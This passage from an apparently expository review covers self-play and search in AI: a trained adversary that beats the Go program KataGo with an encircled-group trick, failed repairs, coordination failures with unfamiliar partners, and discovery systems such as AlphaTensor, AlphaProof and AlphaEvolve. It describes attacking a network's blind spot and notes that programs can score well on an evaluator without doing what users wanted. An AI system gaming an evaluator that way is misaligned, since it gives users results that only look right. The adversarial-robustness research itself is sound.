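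David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the error may occur because the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone along a group. In a loop, the information returns to where it started, so the network could count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of one layer that respond very differently when changing one stone breaks the loop, but they did not trace the cause of the error.

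Apart from this trick, the adversary plays badly. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and one of the researchers, himself a novice, beat it easily. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so they can't represent this cycle.

People can also use the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

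Other Go programs make the same error as KataGo. With no further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search modeled KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. Better evidence comes from people, who have used the strategy to beat both programs as well as FineArt and Sai.

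### Attempts to repair the error

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with encircled groups. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack.

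Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, after another year of training. The second was a nine-round contest. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring points, which might explain its trouble with large loops. The team trained a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly, through self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

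They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program. The table also includes one result, the 27%, from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI:

| Repaired program | Attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encircled group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encircled group | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
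| KataGo, May 2024 | Encircled group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encircled group, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encircled group, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encircled group, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Encircled group | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This is odd because KataGo's input marks the moves this rule makes illegal.

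The repairs made attacks harder, and each one worked well against the attacks KataGo had already faced. But the network seems to have learned particular shapes of loop. To a person, the new loops look almost the same as the old ones and are no harder to defend. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited how many KataGo could train against.

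The transformer's results show that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. That is plausible, but they did not train an equally strong Go program another way for comparison. The cause could also be something more general about neural networks.

*Impartial Games* (2022) found that AlphaZero-style programs had great difficulty learning the game Nim as the board grew. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. The player to move loses against correct play if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of ones, as with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 objects (01, 10 and 11). Removing a single object from those heaps changes who is winning, so positions that look alike often have opposite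 values. Nim programs may fail even in positions they meet often, so more varied opponents would not necessarily help them. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*.

### Rare positions and average strength

Such encircled groups are rare in normal play. Although people had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the error before. The error therefore probably has little effect on KataGo's value for studying ordinary games, or on its superiority over human players who don't know the trick.

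The error also survived because the position is so rare. Suppose a mistake decides one game in 10,000. Correcting it would raise the program's win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, far too small a gain to detect in a match, and self-play would rarely produce an example to learn from. But an opponent who can create the position on purpose can make the same mistake decide almost every game.

KataGo is therefore superhuman in the sense that it beats the best people in normal games, but it is not close to minimax play, which no opponent can exploit. Idealized forms of self-play do converge to minimax play, but a real program such as KataGo can be very strong long before it reaches that level.

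The test was also harsh on KataGo because the team could run its network as often as they liked, and the program could not learn from its defeats. A professional who fell for the same trick would probably do so only once or twice. A program that kept learning while people used it might recover in the same way, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence.

### Conventions that fail with strangers

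In a two-player zero-sum game, a player usually benefits from an opponent's mistake, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake can hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a small example. In the competitive version, a program expects 3 points against the best reply and gets 7 when the human chooses badly. In the cooperative version, it chooses the branch where two good players would get 8 points, but the human's mistake leaves both with 1.

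A partner can cause trouble without making any mistake. Suppose two people who can't communicate each choose a lever. They score only if they choose the same one:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| You choose B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| You choose C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A program that trains with a copy of itself will settle on lever A or B, because both copies can learn the same choice and score 1. Chance events early in training determine which one. If two programs learn separately and then play together, they choose different levers half the time and average 0.5. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen lever C, but they learned to avoid it because it scores less in training.

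This example is a smaller version of one by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their game has nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, so separately trained programs would score only about 0.11 on average. To avoid such arbitrary choices, they changed what the program tries to maximize. If J is the expected score of two policies together:

- self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂)
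- other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

A relabelling swaps things that the rules treat alike, such as levers A and B. With random relabelling, if a program always chooses A, its partner chooses B half the time, so the program averages 0.5. Always choosing C still scores 0.9. In the experiment with ten levers, programs trained with other-play learned to choose the 0.9 lever, and they also scored 0.9 with partners they had not trained with.

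### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hu and colleagues also applied other-play to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can give a limited hint about a partner's cards, such as which ones are blue. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that self-play can produce, in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. The convention works very well between copies of the same agent, but other partners would not understand it.

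Other-play shuffles the colours differently for each player, so players can't give "blue" a secret meaning. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), programs trained this way tend to hint at a card's number to indicate that the partner can play it. The rules put the numbers in a fixed order, so other-play doesn't shuffle them. Hu and colleagues found that other-play programs scored higher than self-play programs when paired with separately trained partners or with people, though they call the human results preliminary. The method uses no human games, but designers have to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. It also doesn't prevent conventions that don't depend on such a symmetry.

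Carroll and colleagues studied these problems in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players. They used one imitator as a training partner for reinforcement learning and kept another for testing.

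Programs trained with copies of themselves did extremely well with those copies but much worse with the test imitator. The program trained with an imitator did far better, even though that imitator was a crude model of a person. In a further test, 60 people each played with one type of program. The program trained with an imitator scored higher than the self-taught ones in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

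The self-taught programs' mistakes were easy to recognize. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The gap was smaller with real people than with the imitator, probably because people learned to work around these habits.

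Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitator behaved more randomly than a self-taught partner, so it may have helped by exposing the program to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work makes it more plausible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a program that learned to cooperate with self-trained partners that each followed a different convention. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this program than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

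*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. The resulting program outperformed earlier methods when paired with separately trained partners and with imitators of people, and the researchers also tested it with 73 people. Much of the trouble in Overcooked seems to come from training with only one kind of partner, and human data is apparently not the only way to supply other kinds.

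### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They move simultaneously and need each other's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer from the moves who is willing to cooperate.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human games. In a version with only two players, France and Austria, it decisively beat top human players. That version is zero-sum but keeps Diplomacy's enormous number of possible moves, so the number of moves does not explain DORA's weakness in the full game.

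DORA's results in seven-player games depended on the other players. When six copies of DORA played one copy of another program, DORA won overwhelmingly. When one copy of DORA played six copies of a program that had learned from human games, it did slightly worse than earlier programs that combined search with human data. The researchers concluded that DORA had learned a strong way to play that was very different from how people play. The lone program in each test had to adapt to how the other six played, which put DORA at a disadvantage in the second test.

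*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) makes the stronger claim that DORA "plays poorly with agents other than itself" in the full game. The original results suggest a smaller deficit, at least against those programs. DORA's clear superiority in the two-player game did not carry over to the full game.

Human data helped the DORA team's Diplomacy program. Paquette, Lu and colleagues had collected more than 150,000 human games for *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) and trained a network to imitate the players. When the DORA team started reinforcement learning from a model trained on human games instead of from random parameters, the program clearly beat earlier ones, both when it was the only copy in the game and when its copies were the majority.

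Later researchers used the human policy during planning as well. In simplified form, their program looks for the policy that maximizes:

expected score − λ · KL(policy, human policy)

The second term is a penalty for departing from the moves people would probably make. With a very large λ, the program only imitates people, and with a λ of zero, it ignores them. With a suitable value, it predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played substantially better. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty to keep useful strategies from disappearing. In Diplomacy, the penalty is meant to keep the program's expectations about the other players realistic.

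### Stratego and hidden information

Self-play can work in games unlike chess and Go, despite its difficulties in Diplomacy. One example is the board game Stratego, in which two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em poker, so the search methods that succeeded in poker would need far too much computation.

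Learning is also less stable than in Go. If a player often bluffs with weak pieces, the opponent should attack more, which makes bluffing less effective and strong pieces more useful. Two copies of a program that train against each other can therefore cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's DeepNash, which dealt with this through a method called Regularized Nash Dynamics. The method penalizes the program for moving away from a reference policy, so the circling dies down until the policy stops changing. That policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats, moving towards a strategy that no opponent can exploit. DeepNash used no search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash won nearly every game against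 earlier programs and ranked third among players on the online platform Gravon.

The best human players were still stronger until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It also starts from random parameters and uses no human games. Early in training, it makes large updates under a strong penalty that keeps its play random. The team then reduces the penalty and the size of the updates together. If the penalty fell too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

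Ataraxos adds a search that can cope with hidden pieces:

1. A separate network, trained on self-play games in which the true pieces are on record, guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be.
2. For each set of guesses, the program tries its possible moves and plays on for up to 40 moves, choosing moves for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated results for each move and shifts its probabilities towards the better ones, as in a single step of training that affects only the current decision.

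In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom the researchers describe as the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars and took about a thirtieth of the games and a five-hundredth of the computing cost used to train DeepNash.

The match was also a modest adversarial test. It lasted three weeks, Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. He did not find a weakness he could reliably exploit. But many people played KataGo for years without finding the encircled-group error, so 20 games can't rule out a similar weakness. Training an adversary against Ataraxos would be a much stronger test.

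*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar success in an online strategy game where players see only part of the map. The program learned only from wins and losses, trained for seven days on four GPUs, and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Hidden information therefore doesn't explain why self-play fails with strangers. Stratego and Generals.io are two-player zero-sum games, so the players have no shared plan that an opponent's unfamiliar habits could ruin. Sokota and colleagues also used their method to set new records in Hanabi for teams of two to five players. The players on each team had learned the game together, so the records don't show how well the program would play with a partner who had learned separately.

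## Searches for new algorithms and proofs

Researchers found a blind spot in KataGo, which had seemed almost unbeatable, by training an opponent to look for one. Programs that search for algorithms or proofs probably have blind spots too, but these matter less because people use the program's results, not the program itself. For example, if a program produces a new way to multiply matrices, anyone can check the algebra.

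The same check can supply the reward during training. The program then needs no opponent, but it loses the curriculum that self-play provides, so its designers have to find another source of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. A check establishes only that a result is correct, and someone still has to compare the result with earlier work to find out whether it is new.

### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

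A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Take one 2×2 matrix with a₁ and a₂ in its top row and a₃ and a₄ below, and another with b₁ to b₄ in the same order. Their product has these entries:

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

This standard method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
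- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

Adding and subtracting these products then gives the answer: c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In c₂, for example, the term a₁b₄ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

Strassen's method needs more additions than the standard method, but its formulas still work when each entry is a matrix, and large matrices take far longer to multiply than to add. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For N×N matrices, the number of operations grows roughly as N^2.81 instead of N³.

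Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, it has 4×4×4 entries. The entry at (i, j, k) is 1 if aᵢbⱼ is a term in cₖ and 0 otherwise, so the starting position contains eight ones.

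In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from each entry (i, j, k). The move represents one multiplication, in which u and v give the combinations of a's and b's to multiply, and w gives the entries of the answer that use the product. The game ends when every entry is zero, and the moves then always form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move.

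Strassen's m₁ corresponds to u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1), because it adds a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ and contributes to c₁ and c₄. The move subtracts 1 from eight entries. Two were 1 and become 0, while the other six were 0 and become −1. The table now has 12 non-zero entries instead of eight, but six more moves clear it, for a total of seven. The standard method removes a single 1 with each move and needs eight moves. A player who looked only one move ahead would prefer the standard method, so it helps to plan further ahead.

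The program that played this game, AlphaTensor, used AlphaZero's combination of a network and a tree search. It received −1 for each move, plus a penalty if it ran out of moves before clearing the table. Fawzi and colleagues made several changes to suit the game:

- Most sizes of interest offer more than 10¹² possible moves, so the network proposes a sample of moves instead of giving a probability to each one.
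- The search judges positions optimistically. A single short solution is enough, and no opponent will steer the game towards a worse one.
- AlphaTensor plays the same problem in about 100,000 equivalent coordinate systems. It can translate a solution found in any of them back into the original one.

AlphaTensor also trained on examples generated by a program. Breaking a tensor into a small number of moves is very hard, but it is easy to choose moves at random and add them up to make a tensor. The team made 5 million tensors this way, each with a known solution, and trained the network to reproduce the solutions while it also learned by reinforcement on the real problem. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than using either alone, even though random tensors differ from the ones that describe matrix multiplication.

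These examples can teach the network longer solutions than necessary, because a tensor the program makes by adding up ten random moves might have a solution in nine. To reduce this problem, *OpenTensor* (2024), a reproduction of AlphaTensor, changed how the examples are made, and its network learned faster.

According to Google DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor began with no knowledge of existing multiplication algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's. People described the problem as a tensor, designed a network for tensors, supplied the equivalent coordinate systems, and limited the numbers allowed in a move, for example to whole numbers from −2 to 2. Because of this limit, AlphaTensor could miss good algorithms that use other numbers.

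After a week of training, it had matched or beaten the best known method for every size the team tried, up to 5×5. These were some of its improvements:

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Multiplications before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 times 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 times 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 |

Arithmetic modulo 2 has only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The method with 47 multiplications works only in arithmetic of this kind, so it did not replace Strassen's for ordinary numbers.

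For ordinary 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different methods with 49 multiplications, where people had known only Strassen's. AlphaTensor also found short methods for multiplying a vector by a small skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. The researchers noticed a pattern in these methods and proved that it works for every size, with about half as many multiplications as the best earlier method.

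Within the month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$*, reduced AlphaTensor's record of 96 multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 to 95. They transformed AlphaTensor's method step by step until they could remove one multiplication. They also found a new 4×4 method with 47 multiplications, starting from the standard one with 64. AlphaTensor had reached 47 first, but their result shows that a search without a neural network could reach it too.

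*Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) describes AlphaTensor as the first approach to build learning directly into the search, but notes that it needed a complicated network and several training phases.

Using fewer multiplications doesn't always save time on a computer, so in another experiment Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time to the reward. For large matrices, AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on an Nvidia GPU and on a Google TPU. These methods used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the additions suited the way the software grouped operations. The methods tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

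### AlphaDev and short sorting routines

Programs that sort long lists usually divide them into very short ones, so they extremely often call routines that sort three to five items. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaDev, a relative of AlphaZero, to write these routines in assembly language, the elementary instructions a processor carries out.

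With each move, AlphaDev adds one instruction to a program. The reward depends on whether the program sorts a set of test inputs correctly and on how short or fast it is. A routine that only compares and moves numbers depends only on the order of its inputs, so testing every possible order proves it correct. AlphaDev saw no programs written by people, but its designers chose which instructions it could use and ruled out some pointless or illegal moves.

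AlphaDev's improvements are small. One of its discoveries removes a single instruction from the standard method for sorting three numbers. That method computes the smallest of A, B and C at a point where an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The smaller of A and B is therefore the same number, so AlphaDev's version skips the comparison with C.

| Routine | Instructions in the human benchmark | Instructions in AlphaDev's version |
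|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

The routines for varying numbers of items became much shorter, but their length does not reliably predict their speed. When the team rewarded measured speed instead, AlphaDev's versions took 4% to 6% less time than the benchmarks.

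The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, accepted AlphaDev's routines for sorting a fixed number of items into their C++ standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues say this was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70% faster for five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

The 70% figure overstates what AlphaDev discovered. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the new trick and partly to avoiding branches, the points in code where the processor must choose what to do next. Their human benchmarks already avoided branches. Much of the gain therefore probably came from replacing old library code, which a person could also have done.

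Mankowitz and colleagues also reported checking about 10³² programs and proving that none shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and repeats some of its code in a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, and uses a small table to look up where each number belongs. Mankowitz and colleagues' proof probably holds for the limited set of instructions AlphaDev could use, but they stated it as if it covered every program.

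Neri then wrote a plain C++ version. In two online tests, AlphaDev's routine took 6% longer than this version with one compiler and 24% longer with another, although the C++ version compiles to 18 instructions. Neri thinks someone had very likely written the same code before. These are small benchmarks on a few machines, but they cast doubt on whether AlphaDev's three-item routine is the fastest available.

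It is also unclear how much the reinforcement learning mattered. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with an older method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. This method failed to find the best routines when it started from nothing, but when it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on routines for a fixed number of items with less computation. AlphaDev did better on routines for varying numbers of items, and it tried at most 12 million programs while the random method tried up to 31 trillion. Learning therefore helped most when no good starting program was available or when shorter code wasn't reliably faster.

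### AlphaGeometry and older algebraic methods

AlphaGeometry's language model learned from computer-generated proofs. It adds useful points or lines that the problem doesn't mention, which a deduction program can't do.

For example, suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A common proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal the corresponding sides of triangle ACD, so their angles match. A program that only draws conclusions about the points it has been given may never add D.

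Trinh and colleagues obtained examples of this step by working backwards:

1. A program draws a random figure, and the deduction engine derives every fact it can about it.
2. For each fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find the smallest set of starting conditions that it depends on.
3. Some points may be necessary for the proof but not for stating the fact. The program moves these from the statement of the problem into its solution.

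About 9 million of AlphaGeometry's 100 million training proofs include an added point. On a new problem, the deduction engine runs first. If it fails, the language model suggests an addition and the engine runs again. The engine both generates the training examples and guarantees that every finished proof is correct.

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for school students. None of these problems appeared in its training data. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them. The best earlier method, Wu's method, solved 10. The mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published this method in 1978. It gives each point coordinates and turns the problem into polynomial equations.

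In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested the method with different software. They solved 15 of the 30 problems on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each. Two of the 15 were among the five that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. The software lacked the constructions needed to attempt four of the problems.

| Method or group of people | Problems solved out of 30 |
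|---|---|
| Deduction rules | 7 |
| Deduction rules and algebra with angles, ratios and distances | 14 |
| Wu's method, in the new test | 15 |
| Average IMO contestant | 15.2 |
| Deduction rules, algebra and human rules for adding points | 18 |
| Wu's method or deduction rules and algebra | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry or Wu's method | 27 |

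Most of AlphaGeometry's score was therefore possible without a neural network. Sinha and colleagues call the combination that solved 21 problems "classic", which is a little unfair to the AlphaGeometry team, who had developed the part of it that handles angles, ratios and distances. The language model still raised the number of problems solved from 14 to 25 with the same deduction engine. Unlike Wu's method, AlphaGeometry also writes proofs that people can read.

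A system may also be able to choose good additions without learning. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes one that reaches gold-medal level by choosing them with rules of thumb.

The 30 problems also included only those that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express, about three-quarters of the IMO's geometry problems, excluding combinatorial geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the original program solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000. The paper introduces the program's successor, AlphaGeometry 2, which did better than the average gold medallist.

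### DiscoRL and the search for a learning rule

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev used learning rules written by people. A learning rule determines how a system changes its parameters after each piece of experience, as AlphaZero's loss function does. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether a program could find alternatives even to basic ideas such as value functions. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented DiscoRL, a rule that a program learned from the experience of many game-playing agents.

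In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network takes the place of the usual equations. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent should change. The search works as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first it is a useless learning rule.
2. Many agents, each in its own game, learn by using this rule.
3. The program measures how well the agents do and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance.
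4. It makes that change, and the agents continue with the new rule.

The agents also output extra numbers with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what they should predict. Some came to predict upcoming large rewards, and others how random the agent's later choices would be. People supplied the games, their scores and the general structure of the agents. They also designed the outer learning process that improves the meta-network, so DiscoRL still relied on some hand-made learning rules.

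The first version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. It outperformed earlier rules designed by people on those games, with an interquartile mean of 13.86, according to *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the study. This average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, and a score of 1 matches a human tester.

Disco57 had been optimized for these games, so its results elsewhere are more informative. Oh and colleagues used it to train new agents in games not used in the search, some of which looked very different and had different controls. They report that it outperformed the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, says the rule outperformed human-designed ones in several unfamiliar tasks. A second version, Disco103, learned from a larger and more varied set of games and was stronger.

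Researchers can prove that a matrix multiplication method is correct, but they can only evaluate a learning rule such as DiscoRL by measuring how well agents learn with it in particular tasks, and it may do worse in others. Oh and colleagues have released Disco103 and the code, so other researchers can test the rule on tasks they choose.

### AlphaProof and practice on translated problems

AlphaTensor's game has one starting position for each size of matrix, but a program that learns to prove theorems across mathematics needs a large and varied supply of statements to prove. It also has to choose from an enormous range of moves, because a step in Lean, the formal proof language, is a line of text. A program that typed at random would almost never write a valid step, let alone finish a proof, so it would get almost no reward to learn from.

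Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, addressed both problems with human data. They first trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

A language model created practice problems for AlphaProof by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but even these were precise statements that were either true or false. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, and it could learn from success at either.

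The rest of the training was close to AlphaZero's. The network suggested proof steps and estimated how many remained, a tree search tried the suggestions, and Lean checked every step. AlphaProof received a reward of −1 for each step, which encouraged short proofs. Reinforcement learning steadily raised its performance on problems it had not trained on above that of the network that had only imitated people. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

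For the hardest problems, a language model also wrote many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those before trying the original again. The table shows how this extra training compared with search alone. The second test consists of problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students:

| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
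|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The training gave higher scores than the longest search but used at least 100 times as much computation. With this training, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but about 20% of those in combinatorics.

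At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The conditions differed from the contestants' because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model, Gemini, generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

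Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematics also requires new ones.

### AlphaEvolve and programs that a language model rewrites

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's method to natural selection. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually another program that the user has written, scores the new programs. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, only correct programs with high scores enter the population, and the selection also favours variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

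Like AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve tries many possibilities and keeps the ones that score well. But it improves a population of programs, while AlphaZero's training improves the network itself. AlphaEvolve's language model has learned from human text how to write code, so it can make sensible changes to the programs from the start.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Other researchers used it to prove new limits on how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to certain problems, including a form of the travelling salesman problem. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the code that multiplies matrices on chips.

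Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source program matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The approach therefore seems to work without Google's models, at least on some problems.

Users still have to describe the problem, write a simple first program and provide the evaluator. The evaluator can be the hardest part, because even when it checks programs exactly, one can score well without being what the user wanted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

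### What human text adds to the search

Human text gives AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve reasonable first guesses in spaces too large to search at random. The text doesn't have to be reliable, because a verifier, not the language model, judges whether each guess is correct. AlphaProof can therefore learn from a mistranslated problem, and AlphaEvolve can discard a bad suggestion.

The mixture also makes a system more general. People had to design AlphaTensor's game, network and supply of examples for tensors. AlphaEvolve can move to a new problem once someone provides a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaProof can attempt any statement that can be written in Lean, although its results in combinatorics show that it did not learn every subject equally well.

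The disadvantage is that the source of a discovery is harder to identify. AlphaTensor's methods came from the rules of its game, its own search and random examples. When AlphaEvolve breaks a record, the result can't have come from published work, but the idea behind it might have. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a faster algorithm.

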